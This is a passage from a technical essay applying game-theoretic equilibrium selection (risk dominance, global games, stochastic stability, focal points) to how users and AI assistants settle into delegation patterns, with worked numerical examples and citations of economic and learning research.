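A human and an assistant rarely have exactly the same payoffs. The human usually makes some effort that the assistant's reward does not include, so it matters which burdens that fall on only one of them would change the result.

Suppose that in Version 1 the woman must check the finished folder whenever she hands over the task. This costs her $c$ whether the assistant interprets her intent or reads her literally, and the assistant's reward ignores it. The players no longer have a common payoff, but the game still has a potential, a single function whose change equals the change in payoff of whichever player switches strategy. It is the old shared payoff minus $c$ in the row where she hands over:

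| Potential | Assistant interprets | Assistant follows literally |
|---|---|---|
| Human hands over | $10-c$ | $-c$ |
| Human dictates | 0 | 8 |

When the woman switches, the potential changes by as much as her own payoff. When the assistant switches, $c$ is the same before and after, so it drops out of the difference. Every deviation loss is therefore a difference between two entries in this table. The proof for shared payoffs still works with the potential in place of the payoff, so the equilibrium with the higher potential is risk-dominant.

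In this case the potential is also the woman's own payoff, so her preference and risk dominance change together. "Hand over and interpret" is both risk-dominant and her preferred equilibrium as long as $c$ is below 2. At $c = 3$ the product is 70 for handing over and 88 for dictation, so dictation is risk-dominant, and it gives her 8 rather than the 7 she would get from handing over. The effort of acting in a way that teaches the assistant what she wants has the same effect, provided that this effort depends only on what she does.

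The damage in Version 2 depends on both players' choices, and no potential can represent it. This can be checked by having the players switch choices one at a time until they return to where they started, and adding up the change in the switching player's own reward at each step. From "hand over and interpret", the woman switches to dictating (−10), the assistant switches to reading literally (+8), the woman goes back to handing over (−20) and the assistant goes back to interpreting (+10). If a potential existed, these changes would sum to zero, but they sum to −12, which is the damage missing from the assistant's reward. This is why the woman can prefer one pattern while risk dominance selects the other.

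A penalty that applies only to the assistant can also work against the woman. If developers penalise interpretation by $k$, perhaps because it takes more computing time, the potential of the better pattern is $10-k$. When $k$ is above 2, "dictate and literal" is risk-dominant, although the woman still gets 10 from the better pattern and only 8 from this one.

### The climbing game

The result for shared payoffs also depends on there being only two actions each. Claus and Boutilier use a three-action game, the climbing game, in which both agents receive the number shown:

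| | B's first action | B's second action | B's third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first action | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| A's second action | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| A's third action | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The two strict equilibria are worth 11 and 7. If the agents had only their first two actions, the equilibrium worth 11 would be risk-dominant because its product of deviation losses is larger (41 × 41 = 1,681, compared with 37 × 37 = 1,369). The third action is not part of either equilibrium, but it changes which outcome cautious players reach.

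Suppose each agent thinks the other is equally likely to take any of its three actions. A's actions then have average payoffs of −19/3, −23/3 and 11/3, and B's have average payoffs of −19/3, −17/3 and 5/3. Both choose their third action and receive 5. If A keeps to its third action, B can get 6 by switching to its second. A can then get 7 by switching to its second action as well. After that, neither agent can gain by switching alone. Both would receive 11 if they switched to their first actions together, but −30 if only one of them did.

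Harsanyi and Selten's procedure gives the same answer when the observer considers only the equilibria worth 11 and 7. An agent that is unsure which one its partner has in mind often does best to take its third action, so the observer expects that action from A with about 73% probability and from B with about 54%. Both agents respond to these forecasts with their third action. The next stage, the tracing procedure, gradually replaces the forecasts with the partner's actual choice. B moves to its second action when the actual choice has about 86% of the weight, and A follows at about 91%. The equilibrium worth 7 therefore risk-dominates the one worth 11, even though the agents share every payoff.

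Claus and Boutilier's learning programs took the same route. Both began with their third actions, then B switched to its second, and later A did too. A's switch was slow because A had to see B's new choice many times to outweigh its earlier experience, while both programs were experimenting less and less.

Other learning methods have also missed the best outcome. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that two methods, each run 50 times, ended at the outcome worth 5. An agent that is the only one to switch away from the pair worth 11 can end up with −30, whereas doing the same from the pair worth 5 never yields less than 0. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, call equilibria with this weakness "shadowed". Researchers still test new methods on the game, and *QSIM* (2026) notes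 that many algorithms get stuck at safer outcomes.

One remedy is to make the learners optimistic. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), a standard learner settled on a payoff of 7, while the same learner with an optimistic update reached 11. Claus and Boutilier had tried a simple form of optimism, where each agent valued an action as if its partner would choose the best match for it. This worked poorly in a game with two equally good equilibria, because the agents could not tell which one to aim for. When the agents also considered how likely their partner was to make the matching choice, they reached one of the best equilibria every time.

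Users and assistants often have a third option that is tolerable whatever the other does. A user can do half the job herself, and an assistant can produce a rough draft that suits most readings of a request. If each expects the other to hedge, they may never try the pattern that is best for both, even if the reward is correctly specified.

### Global games

Harsanyi and Selten assumed a particular kind of uncertainty about the partner. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) derived that uncertainty from the more basic assumption that players know their payoffs only approximately. In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a range of possible games, and each player sees a slightly inaccurate private estimate of them.

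*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) presents an example in which two players each decide whether to invest. Not investing pays 0. Investing pays $\theta$ if the partner also invests and $\theta - 1$ if not. If $\theta$ is above 1, investing is dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the partner does. If $\theta$ is below 0, not investing is dominant. If $\theta$ is between 0 and 1, there are two strict equilibria, and both players prefer the one in which they invest.

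Each player sees $\theta$ plus a small random error, and before seeing it considers every value of $\theta$ equally likely. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A player whose estimate is below 0 does not invest.
2. A player whose estimate is just above 0 thinks it about equally likely that her partner's estimate is higher or lower than hers. There is therefore a chance of nearly one half that the partner's estimate is below 0 and the partner stays out. Investing would then be worth at most about $0 - 1/2$, so she stays out too.
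3. Both players can work this out, so a player with a slightly higher estimate now has the same reason to stay out, and the boundary keeps moving up.
4. The same reasoning works downwards from 1. A player whose estimate is just below 1 thinks that her partner will invest with a probability of at least nearly one half, so she invests.

If players stay out below a boundary $k$, the next boundary is the value $x$ that solves

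$$x = \Phi\!\left(\frac{k-x}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error and $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Whether the process starts from 0 or from 1, it converges to 1/2. Players therefore invest if their estimate is above 1/2 and stay out if it is below. The deviation losses are $\theta$ at the equilibrium with investment and $1-\theta$ at the one without, so 1/2 is also the point at which investing becomes risk-dominant.

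The size of the error does not matter, as long as there is some. A player with an estimate of 0.4 may be practically certain that neither action is dominant, but she stays out because of what her partner may think her estimate is, and this reasoning continues back to the cases below 0. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that, as the error shrinks toward zero, players reach the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-by-two games generally, including those where the players' payoffs differ.

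The handover example shows why the sum of the critical beliefs determines which equilibrium they settle into in such cases. Suppose the cost $c$ of checking a handed-over folder varies in Version 2, and the woman and the assistant each have a slightly inaccurate estimate of it. Each chooses "hand over and interpret" if their estimate is below some cutoff. When the woman's estimate is exactly at her cutoff, the probability she assigns to the assistant interpreting must equal her critical belief. Likewise, at its cutoff, the probability the assistant assigns to a handover must equal its own critical belief. At her cutoff, the assistant will interpret if its estimate exceeds hers by less than the gap between the cutoffs. At the assistant's cutoff, she will hand over if its estimate exceeds hers by more than that gap. These events are complementary, so the two probabilities sum to one.

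The woman's critical belief is $(20+c)/30$ and the assistant's is 4/9. They sum to one when $c$ is about −3.3, which means that dictating takes about 3.3 units more effort than handing over, beyond what the table already includes. At $c = 0$ they sum to more than one, and the pair settles on "dictate and literal", as risk dominance predicts.

The prediction is less certain when players have more than two actions. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner) studies games in which a higher action by one player makes a higher action more attractive to the others. A single outcome still survives as the noise vanishes, but which one may depend on the form of the noise.

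### Whether a user and an assistant fit the theory

The contagion can start only if there is some chance that one action is dominant. In Version 2, uncertainty about the woman's effort can provide that chance, because if her effort to check the work exceeds 10, dictating is better for her no matter what the assistant does. This condition is plausible, since users do meet such tasks, for example a payment that they would have to verify line by line. Uncertainty about the damage alone is not enough, because handing over is still her best response to an assistant that interprets, however large the damage from a misread handover.

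The theorem's assumptions about information fit less well. In a global game, both players have good but separate estimates of the same payoffs. In the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, only the human knows what the reward depends on, so the uncertainty is large and one-sided, and it doesn't shrink towards zero the way the theorem requires. An assistant may get closer to the theorem's conditions after long experience with one user, if each has formed a separate estimate of how well handovers go.

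Public information can also undo the result. Yildiz works through a version in which both players know beforehand that $\theta$ is normally distributed around a value $y$, with standard deviation $\tau$. The outcome depends on

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma}{\tau^2\sqrt{1+\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how strongly the players rely on what both already know, not how sensitive they are to payoffs. A single threshold is guaranteed only if $\lambda$ is below $\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 2.5. If the private errors vanish while $\tau$ stays fixed, $\lambda$ goes to zero and the threshold goes to 1/2. If $\tau$ also shrinks so that $\lambda$ stays at 1, the threshold can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on $y$. A favourable shared expectation lowers the threshold and makes the better equilibrium easier to reach. Users who have all read the same guide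 to an assistant, which its developers also used in training, may be closer to the second case than to the first.

Yildiz also describes a model in which payoffs change each period, usually slightly but occasionally by a lot. A large change can leave only one reasonable action, but after small changes several equilibria usually remain possible and players can carry on as before. If this applies to assistants, a user would probably keep dictating after a minor update, even where handing over had become risk-dominant.

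Morris and Shin treat the chain of reasoning as a way to identify the outcome, not as something players must work through. They note that in symmetric games a simpler rule gives the same outcome. Each player assumes that every possible share of partners choosing an action is equally likely, and makes the best response to that belief. With one partner, this means assuming the partner is equally likely to choose either action. Morris and Shin call such beliefs Laplacian, after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who recommended treating unknown possibilities as equally likely.

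Similar caution applies to language models. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) compared seven language models' choices in stag hunts with rules under which a player cooperates once enough others have reported cooperating. Three such rules matched the models' choices about equally well. The researchers stress that such a match does not show that a model computes a threshold or holds the corresponding belief.

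### Laboratory tests

Experiments with people give the threshold prediction considerable support. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared groups in which everyone knew the payoffs with groups in which each person had only private information. People used thresholds in both conditions, and the thresholds moved with the payoffs as the theory predicted. Thresholds were closer to the predicted value with private information and shifted towards the payoff-dominant equilibrium with common information, but the differences were small. *Sunspots in Global Games* reports that a separate experiment by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007) also found behaviour close to the theory's predictions.

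The theory did nearly as well when the payoffs were common knowledge, even though its argument for a single outcome does not apply there. People may have been following a simple rule that happens to agree with it. Rigos (2022) found in a two-player investment experiment that a minimal change in the visual display markedly changed behaviour. One display led participants to raise their probability of investing gradually as the payoff improved, and their average behaviour matched the risk-dominant equilibrium. The other led them to switch abruptly, and their average behaviour was closer to the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

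Payoffs outside equilibrium can also affect which equilibrium players reach, as risk dominance implies. Heggedal and Helland (2013), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated an experiment in which people choose between competing platforms and almost always end up on the better one. When they raised some of the payoffs outside equilibrium, without changing anyone's best responses or the payoff each player could guarantee, players failed to coordinate on the better platform. Payoff dominance does not explain this, because the equilibrium payoffs had not changed.

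These results don't show whether people follow the global-game prediction or simply assume even odds (Laplacian beliefs), because both predict the same choices in symmetric games. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, separated the two by giving players different payoffs. The best response to Laplacian beliefs predicted individual choices better than the global-game solution did.

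The handover example is asymmetric once a misread handover does damage. If both sides assume even odds, the woman dictates and the assistant interprets, as in the earlier coin-toss calculation. This mismatch occurs both in Version 2, where risk dominance predicts "dictate and literal", and after developers have corrected the assistant's reward, when it predicts "hand over and interpret". If users behave like Heinemann's subjects, a first encounter could therefore end in a mismatch in both cases. Correcting the reward makes the better pattern risk-dominant, but a cautious user still needs evidence that the assistant will interpret her intent more than two times out of three before she hands over.

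## Stochastic stability and the effect of occasional errors

A user gets such evidence mostly from earlier jobs, her own or other people's. Theories of stochastic stability likewise assume that players, apart from occasional errors, respond to what they remember of past play rather than reasoning about each other.

### Adjustment with errors

Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced stochastic stability in 1990. Two papers in the January 1993 issue of *Econometrica* then applied it to games with several equilibria. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a finite population in which strategies that currently do well spread, while random changes of strategy, or "mutations", keep occurring. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) models different people playing the same game over time. Each makes the best reply to incomplete information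 about what others did before, but occasionally someone makes a mistake.

Without errors, a population in such a model can settle into any strict equilibrium and stay there, so where it starts determines where it ends up. Errors let it move from any pattern to any other, and in the long run it spends a fixed share of its time in each, wherever it started. As the error rate shrinks towards zero, the population usually spends nearly all its time in one pattern, which is called stochastically stable.

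We can find the stochastically stable pattern by counting the errors needed to leave each pattern. Suppose that players err independently with probability $\varepsilon$, and that it takes at least $a$ errors to leave pattern A and $b$ to leave pattern B. The chance of leaving in a given period is then of the order of $\varepsilon^a$ for A and $\varepsilon^b$ for B, so the ratio of time spent in A to time spent in B is of the order of $\varepsilon^{b-a}$. If $a$ is larger than $b$, this ratio grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. When errors are rare enough, players therefore spend almost all their time in the pattern that takes more errors to leave.

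### Counting errors in the handover example

Suppose many users and assistants play Version 2, one pair per round. Before acting, each player recalls ten rounds drawn at random from the last thirty and chooses the best response to what the other side did in them. Occasionally a player makes a mistake and does the opposite.

At "dictate and literal", an assistant switches to interpreting once it recalls at least 5 handovers out of ten, because its critical belief is 4/9. A user switches to handing over once she recalls at least 7 interpretations out of ten, because her critical belief is 2/3. So 5 errors by users or 7 by assistants can start a move to the better pattern. In the other direction, a user goes back to dictating when she recalls 4 literal readings, and an assistant goes back to reading literally when it recalls 6 dictations.

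The rest of the move needs no further errors. Once five handovers are on record, assistants that recall all five will interpret, and once seven interpretations are on record, users who recall all seven will hand over. This depends on the record being longer than what each player recalls. If everyone recalled exactly the last ten rounds, five handovers in a row would make assistants interpret for only six rounds before the first of them was forgotten, one short of the seven interpretations that users need.

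| Who errs | Errors needed to leave "dictate and literal" | Errors needed to leave "hand over and interpret" | Pattern that dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 5 | 4 | Dictate and literal |
| Only users | 5 | 6 | Hand over and interpret |
| Only assistants | 7 | 4 | Dictate and literal |

When both sides err, the pattern that takes more errors to leave is the risk-dominant one, and apart from rounding this is true in all games of this kind. Let $p_H$ and $p_A$ be the user's and the assistant's critical beliefs for the better pattern. Leaving the worse pattern requires errors in a share of recalled rounds equal to the smaller of the two, and leaving the better pattern requires a share equal to one minus the larger. The worse pattern is harder to leave exactly when $p_H + p_A > 1$, which is the condition for it to be risk-dominant.

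The result changes when only one side errs, because the payoffs of the other side then decide it. Users' errors can upset a pattern only by changing what assistants do, so if only users err, only the assistant's critical belief matters. It is below one half, which favours the better pattern, and the woman's payoff of −12 has no effect. If only assistants err, only the user's critical belief matters, and at 2/3 it favours the worse pattern.

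This limits what developers can achieve by correcting the assistant's reward. If the assistant shares the −12, its critical belief falls to 4/15. When both sides make errors, leaving the worse pattern then takes 3 errors and leaving the better one takes 4, so the better one dominates. But if only assistants err, leaving the worse pattern still takes 7 errors and leaving the better one still takes 4, because the user's payoffs haven't changed. The worse pattern then dominates, even though the players now share every payoff and the better pattern is risk-dominant.

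### Unequal memories

A difference in memory length can also override risk dominance. Suppose assistants recall only four rounds while users still recall ten, and both sides err. Two handovers are now enough to make an assistant interpret, so leaving the worse pattern takes 2 errors. Leaving the better pattern takes 3, because three dictations make an assistant literal again. The better pattern therefore prevails in Version 2, even though the payoffs are unchanged. It takes fewer errors to change the behavior of the side with the shorter memory, so that side's payoffs matter more.

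*The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) reviews an experiment by Edoardo Gallo on the effect of small samples. Six buyers repeatedly bargained with a computerised seller over 17 units. The program made the best response to a sample of recent demands 95% of the time and a random demand otherwise. Buyers saw some of the seller's past demands, and those with fewer contacts in their network saw fewer. The theory predicts that buyers will get less if some of them see very little, since a few high demands by the seller are enough to lower such a buyer's expectations. In one network every buyer had four contacts. In another, five of the six had only one, and buyers' demands were about 10% lower, as predicted. The groups settled on a common demand in 11 of 13 trials, after 33 rounds on average.

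If memories differ within each side, a population may never settle on a pattern. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) proves that states with lasting miscoordination are unstable when all agents have the same sample size, but that a mixture of sample sizes can often make these states stable.

In Version 1's example, 60% of the players on each side recall two rounds, and the other 40% recall so many that they know the true proportions. Suppose that one third of users hand over and one third of assistants interpret. Players with long memories see a share of one third, which is below their critical belief of 4/9, so they keep to the worse pattern. Players with short memories choose the better action if at least one of the two rounds they recall shows it, which happens with probability $1-(2/3)^2 = 5/9$. Since 60% of 5/9 is one third, the proportions stay the same, and small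 disturbances die out. Four in nine pairs mismatch, although no one errs and both sides have the same payoffs.

### Error rates that depend on the situation

Counting errors determines the long-run prediction only if all kinds of error become rare at the same speed. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, let the error rate depend on the population's current state and prove that suitably chosen small error rates can approximate any long-run prediction that is possible without errors. The precise predictions of the 1993 models therefore depend on an assumption about how error rates vary, not just on the presence of errors.

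In Bergin and Lipman's example, two players get 8 each if both choose the first action and 6 each if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the one who chose the first action gets 0 and the other gets 4. With equal error rates everywhere, a large population spends almost all its time at the equilibrium worth 6, which is risk-dominant. But theorists often interpret these errors as experiments, and Bergin and Lipman see little reason for players to experiment when they already earn the highest payoff in the game. Players stuck at 6 have more to gain from trying something else. If the error rate is $\varepsilon$ around the worse equilibrium and $\varepsilon^a$ around the better one, a large population instead spends almost all its time at the better equilibrium once $a$ exceeds 3/2.

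The same change has a similar effect in Version 2. With errors on both sides, the chance of leaving the worse pattern is of the order of $\varepsilon^5$ and the chance of leaving the better one is of the order of $\varepsilon^{4a}$, so the better pattern dominates if $a$ is above 1.25. If players err 1% of the time in the worse pattern, they must err less than about 0.3% of the time in the better one. Users who are content with handing over might well err that rarely, while those tired of writing out steps try a shortcut now and then.

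A fixed ratio between error rates, such as one side always erring half as often as the other, does not affect the limiting result. It can still matter in practice, because real error rates do not go to zero. Leaving the worse pattern takes five errors by users, and leaving the better one takes four by assistants. If users err 10% of the time and assistants 5%, the probability of five given user errors is 0.00001 and that of four given assistant errors is about 0.000006. On this rough comparison the better pattern is slightly harder to leave, although counting errors alone favours the worse one. Applying the theory to a real assistant therefore requires knowing who errs, how often and under what conditions.

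### When costly errors are rarer

Error rates are less arbitrary if they depend on how much payoff an error loses. The economist Lawrence Blume studied such a rule, log-linear learning, in 1993. One player at a time reconsiders, looks at the partner's current action and chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u(a)}$. This is the payoff-sensitive rule that machine learning researchers use to trace a path to a single equilibrium, except that here $u(a)$ is the payoff against the partner's current choice and the sensitivity $\beta$ stays fixed.

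If the game has a potential $\rho$, the long-run share of time spent in each outcome $s$ follows an exact formula, which Young gives in his review:

$$\mu(s) = \frac{e^{\beta\rho(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\beta\rho(s')}}.$$

In Version 1 the shared payoff is itself a potential. With a sensitivity of 1, the share of the better pattern is

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+e^{8}+1+1} \approx 0.88.$$

Almost all of the remaining 12% goes to "dictate and literal". The better pattern has the larger share because errors there reduce a player's payoff more, which makes them rarer. Players err about once in 22,000 decisions in the better pattern and about once in 3,000 in the worse one. The better pattern's share is 72% at a sensitivity of 0.5 and 98% at a sensitivity of 2.

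The formula does not work for Version 2, which has no potential. When a game has a potential, moves between any two outcomes balance in the long run, so players go from "hand over and interpret" to "hand over and literal" as often as they go back. In Version 2, the payoff changes around the table sum to −12 instead of zero, so no set of shares can balance all four kinds of move at once.

We can still calculate the long-run shares directly from the probabilities of moving between the four outcomes. With a sensitivity of 1, the better pattern's share in Version 2 is about 79%, even though the worse pattern is risk-dominant. In the worse pattern, the user hardly ever hands over by mistake, because she would lose 20. The assistant loses only 8 by interpreting when it should be literal, so it errs more often, and after one such error the user can respond by handing over. In the better pattern,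 either player would lose 10 by erring, so the assistant's smaller loss makes the worse pattern easier to leave. Risk dominance still favors the worse pattern because it compares the products of the two players' losses, 20 × 8 against 10 × 10.

This calculation is for a single pair in which each responds only to the other's latest choice. The economist Ille reaches a compatible result for two-by-two coordination games in general, letting both error rates and sample sizes depend on the loss from an error. The original model's prediction still holds if the payoffs have a certain symmetry or if only relative losses matter, but otherwise it may fail.

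### How long a change takes

These predictions describe the very long run, and a user may not work with an assistant for that long. In Version 2 with errors on both sides, it takes five errors to leave the worse pattern. At an error rate of 10%, the probability of five given errors is $0.1^5$, so the wait is on the order of 100,000 rounds. The actual number depends on how the errors can be spread over the record and how often assistants recall all of them. A user who gives her assistant twenty jobs a day would need almost 14 years to reach 100,000 rounds. At an error rate of 1%, the wait is on the order of ten billion rounds.

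A longer memory makes the wait even longer. If players recall a hundred rounds instead of ten, it takes 45 errors to leave the worse pattern and 34 to leave the better one. The prediction is the same as before, but either change would take longer than any population would last.

Young describes a retirement pattern that continued after the reasons for it were gone. In the early 1960s, a change in American law made retiring at any age between 62 and 65 worth about the same in expected benefits, but retirements still peaked at 65 until well into the 1990s. In his models, as in many of his historical cases, long periods without change alternate with sudden shifts. For example, binding women's feet was a norm in China for centuries and then disappeared almost entirely within a generation.

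*Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...* (Ellison, 2000) shows that a population changes faster when it can move in small steps through intermediate stable states. A pattern's radius is the smallest number of errors that takes players out of its basin of attraction. Its coradius is the number of errors needed to reach it from the least favourable starting point, and a modified coradius reduces that number when the path passes through other stable states. If the radius is larger than the modified coradius, the pattern is stochastically stable, and the modified coradius also sets an upper limit on the order of magnitude of the wait to reach it.

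Suppose the woman's five errors could happen in two stages, with an intermediate habit in which she dictates the steps for the ledgers but leaves the covering letter to the assistant. If reaching this habit takes two errors and moving on to full handovers takes three more, the waits at a 10% error rate are on the order of 100 and 1,000 rounds. Together they are about a hundredth of the wait for a direct change. But the intermediate habit must be stable enough that the pair doesn't slip back before the next three errors happen.

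Change can also be faster if people respond to a few neighbours instead of the whole population, because a small cluster can switch first and the new behaviour can then spread from it. Sandholm surveyed three kinds of evolutionary model whose predictions don't depend on history, and argues that only the models with local interaction make such predictions credibly. Many users learn about assistants locally, for instance from people in their office, so a new habit could take hold there without requiring errors among users everywhere.

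### What errors look like in the laboratory

In *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, Mäs and Helbing (2020) tested whether rare errors can change what a whole group does. Their example has twenty players in a ring, each linked to the two nearest players on either side. Everyone chooses red or blue and gets one unit for each neighbour who chooses the same colour. Half the players get a bonus for red and half for blue, and the two types alternate around the ring.

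If everyone starts with their own favourite colour and the bonus is one unit, no one can gain by switching alone, so without errors the ring stays mixed forever. Suppose two players who prefer blue, on either side of one who prefers red, choose red by mistake. Each then has three red neighbours and does best by staying with red. The next blue player in each direction also has three red neighbours and does best by switching, so red spreads until it covers the ring. Once everyone has chosen the same colour, two such errors don't start a change. With a bonus of three units, they have no lasting effect on the mixed ring either.

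In two laboratory experiments, Mäs and Helbing found that 96% of decisions were best responses to the previous round. But a model in which everyone always makes the best response failed to predict what the groups did. Adding random errors to the model improved its predictions considerably, and the model with errors also correctly predicted when errors would matter. The second experiment supported the hypothesis that errors which follow a pattern can lead a group to a quite different outcome than random errors do, even if they are just as rare.

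In *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, Mäs and Nax (2016) studied the errors themselves, using data from a laboratory experiment on coordination in networks. Again 96% of decisions were best responses. People deviated less often when deviating would have reduced their payoff more, as in log-linear learning. Deviations also varied with people's recent payoffs in ways that suggest trial and error, which fits Bergin and Lipman's point about experimentation. Some people deviated more than others, but there was little sign that deviations clustered in time or among neighbours.

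It is reasonable to treat errors in groups of people as roughly independent, but a single error rate for everyone and every situation is too simple. Young likewise asks how often people depart from the best response and whether they do so less with experience. A 4% error rate in a laboratory game is also weak evidence of the rate among users at work, who may face higher stakes and have more reason to experiment.

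### Copies that err together

Assistants fit the independence assumption much less well. Thousands of users may be working with copies of one model, and a phrase that misleads one copy, such as "archive the old files", will probably mislead the others. In the model with a shared record, leaving the better pattern takes four literal readings by assistants. If these errors are independent and the error rate is 10%, the wait is on the order of 10,000 rounds. If a single fault makes every copy read literally and occurs in 10% of rounds, the wait is about ten rounds.

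Young assumes populations large enough that no individual has much influence on the whole. He allows exceptions for small, close-knit groups, where a respected member can sometimes lead the others to a new norm. A developer that updates a widely used model has this kind of influence over a very large population, and it can choose the direction of the change.

When one event can move all the assistants, the time players spend in a pattern depends on how often events push in each direction, and no longer on how many separate errors it takes to leave the pattern. Suppose updates that make assistants interpret come at a rate $u$, faults or updates that make them literal come at a rate $d$, and each lasts long enough for users to respond. In the long run, players then spend about $u/(u+d)$ of their time in the better pattern. With one helpful update a year and one harmful fault every three years,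 this share is 75%. It can take any value between 0 and 1 depending on the two rates, which is a very simple form of Bergin and Lipman's result.

The condition about users' responses means that users stop handing over more readily than they start. In Version 2, a user who has been handing over goes back to dictating when she recalls four literal readings in ten, but one who has been dictating starts to hand over only when she recalls seven interpretations in ten. A short shared fault can therefore end a good pattern, while an equally short improvement may not end a bad one.

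An experiment with copies of one language model gives a first idea of how groups of identical models respond to errors. Liu and colleagues had the copies play a repeated stag hunt while a program secretly inverted some of their actions. When an action was inverted, the other players saw only the inverted version. In groups of five that needed three players to hunt the stag, about 97% of rounds succeeded when the program inverted one player's actions. When it inverted four players' actions, only 12% succeeded, but the models' original choices would have been enough for success in 78% of rounds. So most of the drop came from the inversions themselves, and the models were fairly slow to give up on the better equilibrium.

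The games lasted at most four rounds, which is too short for a long-run pattern to appear. The program also inverted the same agents' actions throughout, so the experiment does not measure whether copies would err at the same time on their own. Testing that would require giving many copies the same ambiguous instructions and comparing their mistakes.

### Lock-in among users

A pattern can also become harder to leave because other users have adopted it. Hila describes five ways of using AI, from checking and reconstructing every answer to accepting answers by default. In "delegation lock-in", careful users end up accepting by default because checking puts them at a disadvantage once most others have stopped. The players in this account are the users, and the assistant is part of their environment.

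Hila builds on the economist Brian Arthur's theory of how an inferior technology can keep its lead once enough people use it. If $n_A$ people follow path A, here delegation without checking, its value to each of them is

$$U_A(n_A) = \frac{P_A(n_A)}{C_A} + r\,n_A.$$

Here $P_A$ is the quality of the results, $C_A$ is the effort they take, and $r$ is the gain from doing as others do. Quality falls as delegation spreads, because undetected errors multiply and people lose the ability to judge the results. Each new adopter adds $r$ to the value of delegating and subtracts the fall in quality divided by $C_A$. Delegation therefore becomes more attractive as it spreads, as long as $r$ is larger than the amount subtracted.

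The formula shows how lock-in could arise, but the result depends heavily on the formula's form. Because it divides quality by effort, a method that takes almost no effort gets a very high value even if its results are poor. It is also incomplete as a theory of choice, because users would have to compare this value with one for careful use, which it doesn't give. The stated condition requires quality always to fall as adoption grows, but the accompanying discussion allows it to rise at first and fall only beyond some threshold. Hila calls the account of how users change strategy schematic and offers no data or simulation to show how large $r$ is or how fast quality declines.

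Hila also uses two games that need different remedies. One is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each user does better by delegating whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone checked. The only equilibrium is for everyone to delegate. If errors or a campaign led people to check for a while, they would go back to delegating, so a lasting change would require different payoffs, for example through audits or penalties. The other is a coordination game about whether a group discloses its use of AI and records its sources. Both disclosure and silence are equilibria, so a temporary push could permanently move the group to the better one.

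Hila expects real cases to mix the two, and does not predict that everyone will stop checking. A lasting minority of careful users could prevent complete lock-in, and institutions could impose standards. Delegation without checking could also undermine itself if undetected errors pile up until people can no longer tell good work from bad.

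## Choosing between equally good conventions

Payoff dominance, risk dominance and the counting of errors all rely on a difference in payoffs, and often there isn't one. Suppose the woman and her assistant fill the auditors' folder at the same time. She adds invoices, it adds contracts, and each can file by date or by supplier. The folder is worth 10 to each of them if they use the same order and nothing if they don't.

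Neither order is payoff-dominant. A player who deviates alone from either order loses 10, so the product of deviation losses is 100 for both, and every critical belief is one half. If errors are equally common everywhere, a population needs as many errors to leave one order as to leave the other, and in the long run it spends half its time in each. Something other than the payoffs must therefore determine which order the players settle into.

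### Salience

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people solve such problems by looking for a focal point, an option that stands out to both and that each expects the other to notice. In one of his examples, two people win a prize if both say "heads" or both say "tails". They would match half the time if they chose at random, but they match much more often because most people say "heads".

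People might say "heads" out of habit, without thinking about their partner. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) tested this in *The Nature of Salience* by asking some people simply to pick an answer and others to give the same answer as a partner. People matched more often when they were trying to, so habit alone doesn't explain the matching.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, repeated this design with 301 people in the United States and twelve open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a month. They measured the agreement rate, which is the chance that two randomly drawn people give the same answer. If $m_r$ of $N$ people give answer $r$, it is

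$$A = \sum_r \frac{m_r}{N}\cdot\frac{m_r-1}{N-1}.$$

People who picked freely agreed 14% of the time, compared with 31% for people rewarded for matching. When asked for a letter, 42% of those picking freely and 73% of those trying to match chose "a".

Their answers about months show how much a focal point can depend on circumstances. Among people picking freely, no month got more than 12%. Among those trying to match, 36% said November and 29% said January. The experiment took place on 24 November, which probably explains why November came first despite having no other obvious distinction.

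In the filing example, expecting one convention to be slightly more likely is enough to decide a choice. If the woman thinks there is a 60% chance that the assistant will file by date, then filing by date is worth 6 to her on average, and filing by supplier is worth 4. But the assistant may think there is a 60% chance that she will file by supplier. Each would then choose sensibly, but they would file differently and the folder would be useless.

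### Precedent

Players who meet repeatedly can also use their own history. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) studies repeated games between players who have identical preferences but are unsure how their partner will choose among several equilibria. In some of its examples, players use precedents as focal points.

The purest case is one in which the players have no shared names for their options. Suppose the filing software offers two layouts but shows them to the woman and to the assistant under different names and in a different order. On the first job they match with probability 1/2. After a mismatch, they will mismatch again if both keep their layout, and also if both switch. They match only if exactly one of them switches. If each switches with probability $s$, the chance of a match is $2s(1-s)$, which is largest at $s = 1/2$, where it is again 1/2. The best they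 can do is to toss a coin each time until they match. The expected number of jobs up to and including the first match, $E$, then satisfies

$$E = 1 + \tfrac12 E, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E = 2.$$

On average they waste one job, at a cost of 10 to each, and can then repeat what worked.

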